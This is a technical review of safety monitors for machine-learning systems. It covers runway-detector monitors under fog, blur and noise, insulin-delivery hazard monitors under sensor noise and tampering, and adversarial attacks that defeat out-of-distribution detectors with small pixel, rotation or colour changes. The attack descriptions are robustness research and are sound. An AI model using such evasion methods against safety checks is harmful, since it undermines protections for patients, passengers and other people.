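The image-statistics monitor raised more alarms than its design suggests. If the cutoffs exclude 1% at each end of all four distributions, at most 8% of images resembling the training set should fail, but 19% of the clean test images did. Poorly fitting curves could explain part of the gap, but the main reason is probably that 22 runways are too few to show how much the ground around runways varies. A monitor fitted mostly to images of green fields may flag a desert airport even when its runway is easy to find.

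### Results on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered every test image in 15 ways, using five kinds of corruption at three severities. They changed only the pixels and not the recorded position and attitude, so the position rules produced the same result for a clear image as for a very noisy one. They therefore excluded those rules from this experiment.

The table shows a selection of the results, again as percentages of all images. "Caught" means errors caught and "rejected" means correct outputs rejected.

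| Condition | Detector errors | Image statistics: caught / rejected | Activations: caught / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20.2% | 4.1% / 15.0% | 4.0% / 6.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 28.1% / 66.6% | 8.0% / 9.0% |
| Brightness, strong | 60.5% | 60.5% / 39.5% | 20.4% / 9.8% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% / 57.9% | 9.4% / 11.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |
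| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |

Under Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, the image-statistics monitor caught every error because it rejected 99.8% of the images under mild noise and all of them at higher severities. Noise makes neighbouring pixels differ, so it probably pushed the edge amount far outside the training range.

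Rejecting everything is sensible under strong noise, when the detector is wrong four times out of five. Under mild noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, but the monitor rejected almost all of those. In effect, the monitor detected noise and could not separate the noisy images that the detector could handle from those it could not.

The monitor has the same weakness in strong fog. The detector was right on about 71% of the foggy images, and the monitor rejected 94% of those correct results. The written operational design domain excludes fog, so these rejections are defensible, but they mean the aircraft needs another way to land in fog.

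Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, caused the opposite problem. At medium severity it almost doubled the detector's error rate, to 38.6%, yet the image-statistics monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as for clean images. It caught 16% of the errors (6.0 of the 38.6 percentage points), slightly fewer than if it had rejected the same number of images at random. Frosted blur scrambles detail locally without making the whole picture darker, paler or perfectly smooth. That may be why all four statistics stayed within their normal ranges. Medium defocus blur, which smooths the picture as an unfocused lens does, triggered an alarm on every image.

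A designer who tested this monitor only on defocus blur would wrongly conclude that it detects blur in general. Frosted blur did raise the monitor's coverage to 70% at the strongest setting. The most dangerous corruption for this monitor is one that confuses the detector but leaves the statistics looking normal.

### Why the activation monitor failed with the detector

On clean images, the activation monitor had the most informative alarms. Under noise, the share of errors it caught fell from 20% to 12%, then to about 6% at the two higher severities. Under the strongest noise, it also rejected 46% of the correct detections, up from 8% on clean images, so it was much more likely to reject a correct result than a wrong one. At that severity, 36% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 89% of those it accepted, so a pilot would have done better to trust the detections it rejected.

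A box monitor can miss a wrong detection if the values it produces fall inside a box. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that values inside a box need not come from that box's class, although values outside every box are certainly unlike the training values. Their method assumes that inputs of the same class produce similar values near the network's output and that inputs of different classes produce different ones. A corrupted image can break that assumption. If noise causes the network to classify a road as a runway, the last layer may contain much the same values as it would for a real runway.

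The other possibility is that the detector draws no rectangle at all. The monitor reads values only for rectangles that the detector outputs, so when the detector misses a runway, the monitor may have nothing to check and accept the image. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't separate missed runways from misplaced rectangles, but it fits the odd pattern under noise, which would push many of the values for correct detections out of their boxes. Strong defocus blur produced a milder version of the same pattern, with the monitor rejecting 40% of correct detections and 21% of errors.

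Increasing brightness, by contrast, raised the activation monitor's coverage from 20% on clean images to 34%. Perhaps the detector kept drawing rectangles on washed-out images, but with unusual activations. The monitor's performance under corruption depends on how the particular corruption makes the detector fail, which designers may not know in advance.

This dependence conflicts with a principle of aviation design. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) argues that a monitor needs a higher level of assurance than the function it checks, and that no failure of the machine-learning component should cause the monitor to fail. A monitor that relies only on evidence from inside the network cannot easily meet that requirement. It can still be useful, as the results on clean images show, but it shouldn't be the only protection.

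### Other ways to check a runway detector

One possible fix is for the monitor to treat the network's answer as unreliable by default. The monitor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* does this by checking for internal features associated with runways, such as edges and threshold markings. Each feature it finds can only increase trust in the answer. If noise wiped out those features, the monitor should raise an alarm even though the network had found nothing.

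That monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using 34 of 512 features. But the test measured how well it distinguishes image crops that contain a runway from crops that do not, which is easier than recognising when a visible runway has been located wrongly. It was not tested on fog, blur or noise, and about a fifth of the selected features track the image's style more than the runway.

Knowledge about the runway itself offers a more independent check. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use the runway's known dimensions to test whether a network's answer is geometrically possible. Their method adapts a check that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals:

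1. The network predicts the image position of the four runway corners and how uncertain it is about each.
2. The system finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit all four corners.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from there.
4. It compares these positions with the network's predictions, scaled by the stated uncertainties, and raises an alarm if the mismatch is too large.

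Four corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two spare measurements make the check possible. In a test that shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones, because no camera position could produce such a picture.

The check fails if the corners move together in a way that matches another possible view of the runway. Valentin and colleagues point out that perfectly correlated errors would be impossible to detect. The check also depends on the network's own estimates of uncertainty, which may be badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. If noise makes the network overstate its uncertainty, the mismatch looks less significant and the check can miss a fault. Because the 184-metre shift was artificial, the experiment does not show how often real fog or noise would produce errors that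 the check can detect.

### Whether the false alarms are tolerable

Dario and colleagues argue that, although each monitor has weaknesses, the three types complement each other. Their results partly support this. On clean images the monitors caught 4.6, 4.1 and 4.0 points of error separately and 9.7 together, so they mostly caught different errors. But they also mostly rejected different correct outputs, so false alarms accumulated too. Using only position rules and activations would have left an error rate of 17.6% among accepted images, about the same as using all three monitors. Adding image statistics raised the share of correct outputs rejected from 20.3% to 31.1%.

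The best reason to accept that drawback is that image statistics provided most of the protection against corrupted images. The paper recommends using them to remove obviously abnormal images before the activation monitor checks the rest. This order makes sense for noise and defocus blur, but it gives little protection against medium frosted blur, which the image statistics miss and which also weakens the activation monitor. Under that blur, the two together caught 29% of the errors, slightly fewer than rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught.

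The authors also argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for corrupted images because corruption is rare. If one image in a hundred had strong fog and the rest were clean, the image-statistics and activation monitors would together wrongly reject about 20.7% of all images, compared with 20.2% without any fog. The increase is small, but most of the false alarms come from ordinary images, so the rarity of corruption does not justify them.

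How much these false alarms would disrupt a landing depends on when they occur. A landing system would normally combine the camera's estimate with other measurements over time, so it could probably tolerate losing scattered images. Losing every image at a particular airport would make the system useless there. Dario and colleagues treat each image separately, so we cannot tell from their figures which of these would happen. Losing every image at an airport seems quite likely with a monitor that uses image statistics, since the brightness and colour of the ground change little during a short approach.

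The authors conclude that the availability they achieved is still too low for safety-critical systems. That seems right, but the remaining errors are at least as serious a problem. The target in aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An error rate per image can't be compared directly with that target, because one misplaced rectangle may not cause an accident. But if a monitored detector is wrong on more than one in six accepted images, the rest of the aircraft would have to correct many errors.

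Better components could improve these results considerably. The detector is small, and the authors chose simple monitors to illustrate each type. Torens and colleagues, for example, also describe a version of the image statistics that considers all four properties jointly, so it can detect unusual combinations of individually normal values. Dario and colleagues report each monitor at only one setting, and a looser threshold might give a better balance on clean images. More varied training data might reduce the false alarms. *LARD 2.0* (2026), an enlarged version of the dataset, covers hundreds of major airports and labels images by whether they fall within a tighter operational design domain.

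The results could be better or worse with real cameras. The original dataset includes footage from actual landings, but Dario and colleagues excluded it because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. They also simulated fog by applying a filter to the finished image, whereas real fog hides distant objects first, and the runway is usually the most distant thing the system has to detect.

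## Safety monitors for automated insulin delivery under sensor noise

An automated insulin delivery system measures a person's glucose every few minutes and adjusts their insulin dose. Its sensor always has some error, so its safety monitor has to work with noisy readings. Unlike the runway monitors, this monitor takes in a few numbers with known medical meanings, which lets engineers write rules for which doses are dangerous. Researchers have tested how noise affects a monitor's predictions and whether medical rules make those predictions more stable.

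### The loop and its monitor

A sensor under the skin measures glucose, a control algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The dose then affects later readings. Patients often add doses by hand to cover meals (*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, 2026). Use of commercial systems is growing, according to *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026), but fully automatic control in everyday life remains difficult.

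Too much insulin can push glucose below 70 mg/dL (hypoglycaemia) and cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. Too little lets it rise above 180 mg/dL (hyperglycaemia), which can damage tissue. Insulin takes hours to work, so the controller also has to estimate how much insulin from earlier doses is still active (insulin on board).

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor placed between the controller and the pump. It reads the sensor data and each dosing command, and predicts whether the command will lead to a dangerous glucose level. After an alarm, it either stops the insulin or gives a fixed large dose, depending on the hazard it predicts. In simulations, hazards occurred about three hours after a fault on average, so this monitor has far more time to act than one in a car.

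But a false alarm can directly harm a patient who was fine, because the correction changes their dose. One monitor in the study, a decision tree, prevented 40% of the hazards but caused 227 new ones.

Machine learning has a different role here than in the earlier cases. Zhou and colleagues used conventional software for the controllers and neural networks for several of the monitors.

### How noise changed the predictions

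Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) ran an early direct test of a monitor's own robustness in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They used two patient simulators, Glucosym and UVA-Padova, with 20 patient profiles in total and 8,800 runs on each simulator. Each run covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise, like a night's sleep, and they injected faults into the controller.

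They trained two kinds of neural network to predict hazards. The simpler one is a multilayer perceptron, which has no memory. The other is a recurrent network, which processes the last 30 minutes of data in order. They scored both with F1, which combines missed hazards and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hazards caught / (2 × hazards caught + false alarms + hazards missed)

A monitor that catches 80 of 100 hazards and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 of 160/200 = 0.8.

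The researchers then added random Gaussian errors to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 1 times that of the readings. In Glucosym, the recurrent network's F1 fell by 36.8%, from 0.93 to roughly 0.6, while the simpler network's fell by 9.1%, from 0.89 to about 0.8. The recurrent network was the better monitor on clean data but lost more under noise, possibly because errors in its stored past readings affect it as well as errors in the current one.

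The upper end of that noise range is severe. If glucose readings in the data have a standard deviation of 40 mg/dL, noise of the same size would make a true value of 100 mg/dL read below 60 or above 140 about one time in three. Modern sensors are usually much more accurate. The results show that the networks are sensitive to noise, but the largest drops are probably bigger than a working sensor would cause.

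In UVA-Padova, the simpler network's F1 rose as the noise increased. On clean data it had missed many hazards. The authors think that noise made it raise many more alarms, some of which happened to be correct. A rising score can therefore hide unstable predictions, so the study also measures robustness error, the share of predictions that change when the input is perturbed:

robustness error = (number of inputs for which f(x) ≠ f(x + Δ)) / N

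Here x is the original input, Δ the perturbation, f the monitor's prediction (safe or unsafe) and N the number of inputs. If noise changes 100 of 1,000 predictions, the robustness error is 0.1. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a robustness error of zero, even though it detects nothing unsafe. The measure also counts a lost alarm and a new false alarm equally, although losing an alarm may be much worse.

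Deliberate changes to the input had more effect than noise. In one example, a network classified a command as unsafe with 93.39% confidence, then as safe with 99.98% confidence after a tiny change to its input. A rule that accepts only confident predictions would not have caught this error. The attack requires full access to the network and the ability to alter both the readings and the commands it receives. When the attacker could only send queries to the monitor, the recurrent network's robustness error was below 0.23, about half its level under the stronger attack, and the simpler network's predictions barely changed.

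The test measures only the monitor's predictions, not what would happen to a patient. In a real system the controller would receive the same faulty reading, so both could fail together, as with Tesla's shared cameras. Gaussian noise is only one kind of sensor error. A sensor can also drift until someone recalibrates it, or produce a single wildly wrong reading. The authors describe their results as preliminary.

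### Training a network with medical rules

To make the networks more stable, Zhou and colleagues wrote 12 safety rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measurements change over time. One rule covers a controller that increases insulin when glucose is already low and falling:

glucose < target, and glucose falling, and insulin on board rising, and command = increase insulin → too much insulin

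Suppose the target is 120 mg/dL. Glucose has fallen from 115 to 110 since the last reading, insulin on board has risen from 1.8 to 2.0 units, and the controller orders more insulin. All four conditions hold, so the rule classifies the command as unsafe.

During training, a network receives a penalty for disagreeing with the rules:

total loss = ordinary loss + w × |y − r|

The ordinary loss measures how badly the network predicts actual hazards. The network's output y runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), r is 1 if any rule classes the command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w sets the strength of the penalty. When r is 1, the penalty is 0.8w for an output of 0.2 and 0.1w for an output of 0.9. The rules influence what the network learns but do not override it, and the finished monitor does not need to check them.

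At best, this training cut the average robustness error by 54.2% under deliberate changes and by 22.2% under noise. For every 100 predictions that changed before the training, about 46 would still change in the first case and 78 in the second. The improvement under noise is the relevant one for a patient with an ordinary sensor.

The table gives each monitor's F1 on clean data.

| Monitor | Glucosym | UVA-Padova |
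|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simpler network | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Simpler network trained with rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Recurrent network trained with rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The authors conclude that the rules improved robustness without reducing accuracy. That holds for the simpler network, but the recurrent network's F1 fell by 0.07 and 0.05. A plausible reason is that the rules are often wrong. The penalty would help a weak network that makes worse mistakes than the rules do, but pull a strong one towards the rules' errors.

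### Whether plain rules are safer

In the table, the rules alone scored lowest in both simulators, which is evidence that a monitor made only of rules would not be safer. But the result depends heavily on which rules the monitor uses. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues added limits to similar rules, so that the rule above would apply only when insulin on board exceeded a certain amount. They learned the limits for each patient from simulated runs with faults. This monitor reached an F1 of 0.97 in Glucosym and 0.98 in UVA-Padova, while the best neural network in that study reached 0.88 and 0.94.

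The rules were also less affected by a change in conditions. On runs without injected faults, the F1 of the machine-learning monitors fell by at least 48.9%, compared with 3.9% for the rules.

The rules lost much of their advantage when the limits came from other patients. For three patients reported separately in the study, personal limits gave an F1 of 0.94 to 0.97, and the monitor missed at most 2% of hazards. With limits learned from a group of other patients, F1 fell to between 0.78 and 0.84, and the monitor missed 21% to 28% of hazards. An easily read rule can still contain a limit that is wrong for the patient. A patient's response to insulin can also change, so even personal limits may need updating.

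Neither study tested how noise affects the rule-based monitor. The 2021 study assumed correct sensor data, and the 2022 study tested noise only on the networks. A calculation suggests that rules could be sensitive to noise too. Suppose glucose is falling by 5 mg/dL between readings, and each reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. The error in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of about 14 mg/dL, so glucose would appear to be rising 36% of the time, and in those cases the example rule would not apply.

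Fitting a straight line through six readings reduces that figure to about 2%. The rules in the 2022 study use values summarised over a window of readings, which should give them some protection against noise. Using several readings slows the response when glucose suddenly changes direction, though a delay of a few minutes matters less for insulin delivery than for a car.

### Proving how far a reading can move the output

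Another possible advantage of simple monitors is that engineers can analyse them mathematically instead of testing them on samples of noise. Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed such an analysis for RTLola, a language for writing monitors. They call a monitor ε-δ-robust if changing its inputs by at most ε in total never changes its outputs by more than δ. For a chosen ε and a limited number of readings, a solver searches all pairs of input sequences that differ by at most ε for the largest difference in output.

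One example is a filter that removes suspicious glucose readings. It passes on any reading below 300 mg/dL and otherwise repeats the last accepted value. If the last accepted value was 112 and the sensor wrongly reports 315, the filter outputs 112 again.

The paper says this filter's output never changes by more than its input, which is true for most readings but not at the cutoff. If the last accepted value is 112, a reading of 299 produces 299 and a reading of 301 produces 112, so a change of 2 in the input changes the output by 187. Glucose would rarely jump from 112 to 299 between readings, but a faulty sensor could report such a jump. An exhaustive search can find this kind of case, but a test with random noise would probably miss it.

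The analysis does not cover the alarm, which the example monitor raises when the filtered value is above 120 or below 60. Finkbeiner and colleagues call such checks fragile by nature, because a reading of 60 is acceptable and anything slightly lower triggers an alarm. A designer could still use a proven error bound to set a safety margin. If the filtered value is never off by more than 10 mg/dL, an alarm at 70 or below will catch every true value of 60 or below, but it will also sometimes go off when the true value is as high as 80.

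The solver took at most 100 seconds for a somewhat more complex insulin monitor that is robust, and much longer for a monitor that is not robust. The method was presented as work in progress. Researchers can also compute formal bounds for some neural monitors, but the calculation is harder.

### Later tests with faulty sensors and new patients

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023), a later system from the same group, also corrects the dose. Its networks, trained with medical rules, forecast glucose up to two hours ahead and plan a series of doses to keep it in a safe range. The system averted 92.8% of hazards in 6,545 simulated runs, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a similar set of networks trained without rules. It raised false alarms in 5.4% of the runs without hazards, but its corrections caused no new hazards.

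Some evidence suggests that the monitor tolerates ordinary sensor noise. Its short-range forecasts had a typical error of 0.38 mg/dL in Glucosym and 2.85 mg/dL in UVA-Padova, which simulates a noisy sensor. Even with the larger error, they missed no hazardous runs.

Those results are for sensor data that nobody has tampered with. The researchers also simulated attacks on the sensor. They used a separate detector to find the attacks and reconstructed the patient's state from earlier readings. The share of hazards averted fell only to 88.7%, but glucose dropped below 70 mg/dL in 3.5% of the runs, five times the original 0.7%. Hypoglycaemia is the more urgent danger, so the small fall in hazards averted understates the harm.

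A detector for tampered readings may also work better for some patients than others. In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on recorded data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes. One detector missed many falsely high readings from a patient whose glucose was often high anyway. Training the detectors on the patients least affected by the attack, with some tampered readings included, raised the share of attacks caught. Across three medical datasets, the average relative increase was 16.2% against an attacker with limited knowledge of the glucose-predicting network and 3.93% against one with full knowledge.

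In both cases the attacker did not know about the detector, so made no attempt to evade it. The researchers also set most of the detectors to treat half of their training data as suspicious, which means a detector trained only on genuine readings would flag half of those readings. With a reading every five minutes, even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about three false alarms a day.

Other work applies monitors to controllers that themselves use machine learning. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight kinds of controller on one simulated patient per group and tested them on nine others. For seven of the eight, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients.

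Adding a monitor that forecasts how each proposed dose would affect the individual patient, and discourages risky doses, raised the time in range by 3 to 8 points for six controllers in type 1 diabetes. It made almost no difference for the other two. A monitor with fixed rules often made control worse. It gave large doses for high glucose, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which pushed it up again. The fixed rules could do better when the controller was very poor, because the forecasting monitor can only choose among doses that the controller was already likely to propose.

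Sensor noise matters most for the forecasting monitor when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where small errors in the readings can make it repeatedly recommend unnecessary sugar. Kwon and colleagues therefore switch the monitor off in that range and rely on the controller alone. If glucose falls below 60, an emergency rule blocks insulin and gives sugar. Hypoglycaemia begins at 70, so a patient can become hypoglycaemic while the monitor is off.

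## Image detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A glucose monitor reads a few numbers, and doctors know which values are dangerous. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, none of which means much on its own. Most image monitors therefore calculate how much a new image differs from the training images, rather than applying rules about what it should contain. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly attacked these out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors to see how small a change to an image can defeat them.

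### How a detector scores unfamiliarity

A classifier with K classes produces raw outputs z_1 to z_K, which softmax turns into probabilities p_1 to p_K. Let h be the activations in the layer just before those outputs. Three common scores, written so that a higher value means a less familiar image, are:

- Softmax confidence: s = 1 − max_i p_i
- Energy: s = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)
- Mahalanobis distance: s = min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

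In the last formula, μ_k is the average of h over the training images of class k. The covariance matrix C describes how much each activation normally varies and how much the activations vary together. The score is the squared distance from h to the nearest class average, measured relative to that normal variation.

Suppose a network trained only on images of cats, dogs and horses receives a photograph of a cat and one of a fox. Its two activations average (10, 2) for cats and vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25.

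| | Cat | Fox |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs for cat, dog, horse | 8, 2, 1 | 4, −2, −3 |
| Softmax score | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Energy score | −8.0 | −4.0 |
| Activations | 13, 2.1 | 10, 4 |
| Mahalanobis score | 2.3 | 16 |

The cat and the fox have the same softmax score because it depends only on the differences between the raw outputs, and each of the fox's outputs is 4 lower than the cat's. The energy score also depends on how large the outputs are, so it separates the two. The Mahalanobis score is (13 − 10)²/4 + (2.1 − 2)²/0.25 ≈ 2.3 for the cat and 0 + (4 − 2)²/0.25 = 16 for the fox. The fox scores higher, even though it is closer to the average cat by ordinary distance (2 units against 3), because it differs in an activation that hardly varies among cats.

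These invented numbers make softmax look worse than it often is. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) benchmarked nearly 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that none was best on every dataset.

### Changes too small to see

A network computes its score from the pixels, so anyone with a copy of the network can compute which direction to change each pixel's value to raise or lower the score. The attacker changes every value slightly in that direction, recalculates and repeats, keeping each value within a limit ε of the original. Digital images usually have 256 brightness levels per colour, so a limit of 1/255 allows a change of one level, which nobody would notice.

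Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, ran this attack in both directions. In their example, an attacker alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign, or alters a picture of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it. They trained networks on German traffic signs and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes, and tested each network against six sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows the AUC before and after a ten-step attack with a limit of one level.

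| Familiar images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.98 → 0.73 | 0.98 → 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.92 → 0.10 | 0.89 → 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.72 → 0.02 | 0.71 → 0.18 |

An AUC of 0.10 is much worse than chance, because the detector rates the familiar image as stranger than the unfamiliar one in nine pairs out of ten. The traffic-sign detectors seem to have held up better by AUC, but they did badly at a usable threshold. When the threshold accepted 95% of the signs, the softmax detector let through 98% of the unfamiliar images under attack, up from 1% without the attack.

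Larger networks had the same weakness. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked a large vision transformer that could tell CIFAR-100 from the very similar CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.98, slightly above a human benchmark of 0.96. After he changed 128 unfamiliar images by at most one level, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.41 with the Mahalanobis score and from 0.94 to 0.27 with softmax. The AUC of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, fell from 0.95 to below 0.10. With the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training set as a whole, the AUC fell only from 0.97 to 0.72. Averaging the scores of several detectors also helped.

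Chen and colleagues proposed ALOE, a defence based on adversarial training. At each training step, an algorithm finds the most damaging small change to each image, and the network learns from the changed version. ALOE does this for familiar images and for a separate collection of unfamiliar ones. The network is trained to give every class the same probability when an image is unfamiliar. In their own CIFAR-10 test, ALOE's AUC under attack was 0.91.

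Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, then raised the limit from one level to eight. They argue that this still doesn't alter what an image shows. With a softmax score, ALOE fell from 0.84 on unaltered images to 0.29 under attack. Almost every earlier defence did worse than chance, and a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.995 to 0.000.

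Some of those defences had looked better because their designers had attacked the classifier, assuming this would also test the detector. One, OSAD, had an AUC of 0.81 when the attack targeted the classifier and 0.54 when it targeted the detector. The paper's own method, ATD, trains a separate network to recognise unfamiliar inputs, partly from artificial examples. Its AUC under attack was 0.69 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100.

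Most of these attacks require a copy of the network and control over the image after the camera has recorded it. These requirements are hard to meet when attacking a car, but easier when attacking a system that accepts uploaded pictures.

### Rotation, scaling and colour

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested changes closer to what a camera might produce. It applied them to photographs of house numbers, which detectors trained on CIFAR-10 should reject. For each photograph, a search program tried about 2,000 versions and kept the one that the detector scored as most familiar. In one test the program could rotate, shift, scale and skew the picture, and in another it could alter brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The program needed only the detector's score, not a copy of the network.

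The table compares the AUC for unaltered photographs with the AUC after each kind of search, including one over small pixel changes.

| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel changes | Rotation, scaling etc. | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| ACET | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| CEDA | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ATOM | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| CSI | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

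GOOD, ACET and CEDA were trained to withstand pixel-level changes, but all three were much weaker against rotation and scaling. When photographs of faces replaced house numbers, CEDA's AUC under rotation and scaling was 0.34. CSI was weaker against pixel-level changes than against rotation and scaling, probably because its training included transformations similar to those in the test. ATOM, which combines adversarial training with a search for informative unfamiliar images, did well against pixel-level changes, rotation and scaling.

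A detector seems to be robust mostly to the kinds of change included in its training, which is a problem if its designer can't list every change in advance. The test is harsher than ordinary use, though, because it reports the worst of 2,000 versions. Still, a camera taking ten frames a second records 2,000 frames in just over three minutes, so some bad views will occur by chance. Missing one frame may do little harm if the detector raises an alarm on the frames around it.

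### Defences since 2022

The strongest results under attack come from methods that retrain the network. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) proposed AROS in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. AROS treats an image's activations as a point moving under a differential equation. Training encourages familiar inputs to settle at one stable point and unfamiliar inputs at another, so that the effect of a small perturbation fades. AROS needs no real unfamiliar images for training, because it samples artificial activations from regions where familiar ones are rare.

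With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, AROS had an AUC of 0.88 on unaltered images and 0.80 under a 1,000-step attack with a limit of eight levels. A stronger attack that adapts to the defence lowered the AUC to 0.76. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the AUC was 0.74 on unaltered images and 0.67 under the 1,000-step attack. The training does not guarantee stability for every image, so the evidence that AROS is robust depends on these attacks having been strong enough.

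There is some reason for caution, because ATD's AUC fell from 0.69 to 0.37 when Mirzaei and Mathis tested it. They attribute such differences to stronger attacks and harder image sets. The earlier test had included handwritten digits, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images. Even with AROS, a threshold that correctly identified 95% of one group would misclassify 45% of the other under attack.

PRO, which Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses an attack as part of the detector. Let g(x) be the classifier's confidence. PRO searches for the small change δ that lowers it most:

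g*(x) = min g(x + δ), with no pixel changed by more than ε

Confidence usually falls further for unfamiliar images. If a familiar cat and an unfamiliar fox both start at 0.95, the search might lower the cat to 0.93 and the fox to 0.70, which makes them easy to separate. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand image corruption, the best version of PRO let through 20% of unfamiliar images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones, compared with 30% for the best competing method. PRO helped much less on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because the network's confidence in familiar images was also easier to lower.

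Those results are for unattacked images. In 2026, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio attacked PRO and several older scores and compared them with their own method, ROSS, in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10 for attacks limited to eight levels. Both PRO and ROSS here build on GEN, a score based on the spread of the softmax probabilities.

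| Detector | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Energy | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| PRO | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| ROSS | 0.57 | 0.54 |

PRO lowers confidence and never raises it. Stoica and colleagues argue that this partly protects it against an attacker who lowers the confidence of a familiar image, but leaves it exposed to one who raises the confidence of an unfamiliar image.

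ROSS makes 25 copies of the image with random noise and scores each one. It takes the median score M and the typical deviation from that median, D. If M is above a cutoff c, which 95% of familiar images exceed, the final familiarity score is

c + (M − c) × (1 + λ/D)

where λ sets how much stability counts. With c = 0.6, M = 0.8 and λ = 0.05, an image whose scores barely vary (D = 0.02) gets 1.3, while one whose scores vary more (D = 0.1) gets 0.9. If M is below the cutoff, the final score is simply M. Without this condition, ROSS would reward images that the network consistently finds unfamiliar.

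ROSS needs no retraining and took only about 1.2 times as long per image as plain softmax on a graphics card. But its AUC of 0.54 is barely better than chance, and its AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.44. ROSS also did worse than many detectors on unaltered images, with an AUC of 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Using less noise raised that to 0.91, but the AUC was then only 0.19 under the strongest attack on unfamiliar images.

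Stoica and colleagues aimed their main attacks at the underlying score, not at ROSS as a whole. They also tried an attack on ROSS itself, with a limit of four levels, and found it weaker. ROSS and AROS are hard to compare directly because Stoica and colleagues attacked one group of images at a time, while Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both.

### Tramèr's reduction

Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) helps explain why progress against attacks has been slow. Tramèr proved that if a robust enough detector exists, so does a robust classifier, which researchers have struggled for years to build.

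Take a classifier with a detector attached, and an unaltered image x of a known class. Suppose that:

- the system gives the right answer for x without raising an alarm
- for every altered version of x within distance ε, it either gives the right answer or raises an alarm

Tramèr uses this system to construct a classifier that never raises an alarm and is right for every altered version within ε/2. Given an altered image x′, the classifier first runs the original system. If the system raises no alarm, the classifier uses its answer. If the system raises an alarm, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and uses the answer for that image.

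The search always succeeds because x is within ε/2 of x′, and the system accepts x. Any other accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, and the system correctly classifies every image it accepts within that distance. If the original system meets both conditions for 80% of images, the new classifier withstands attacks of half the size on at least that 80%.

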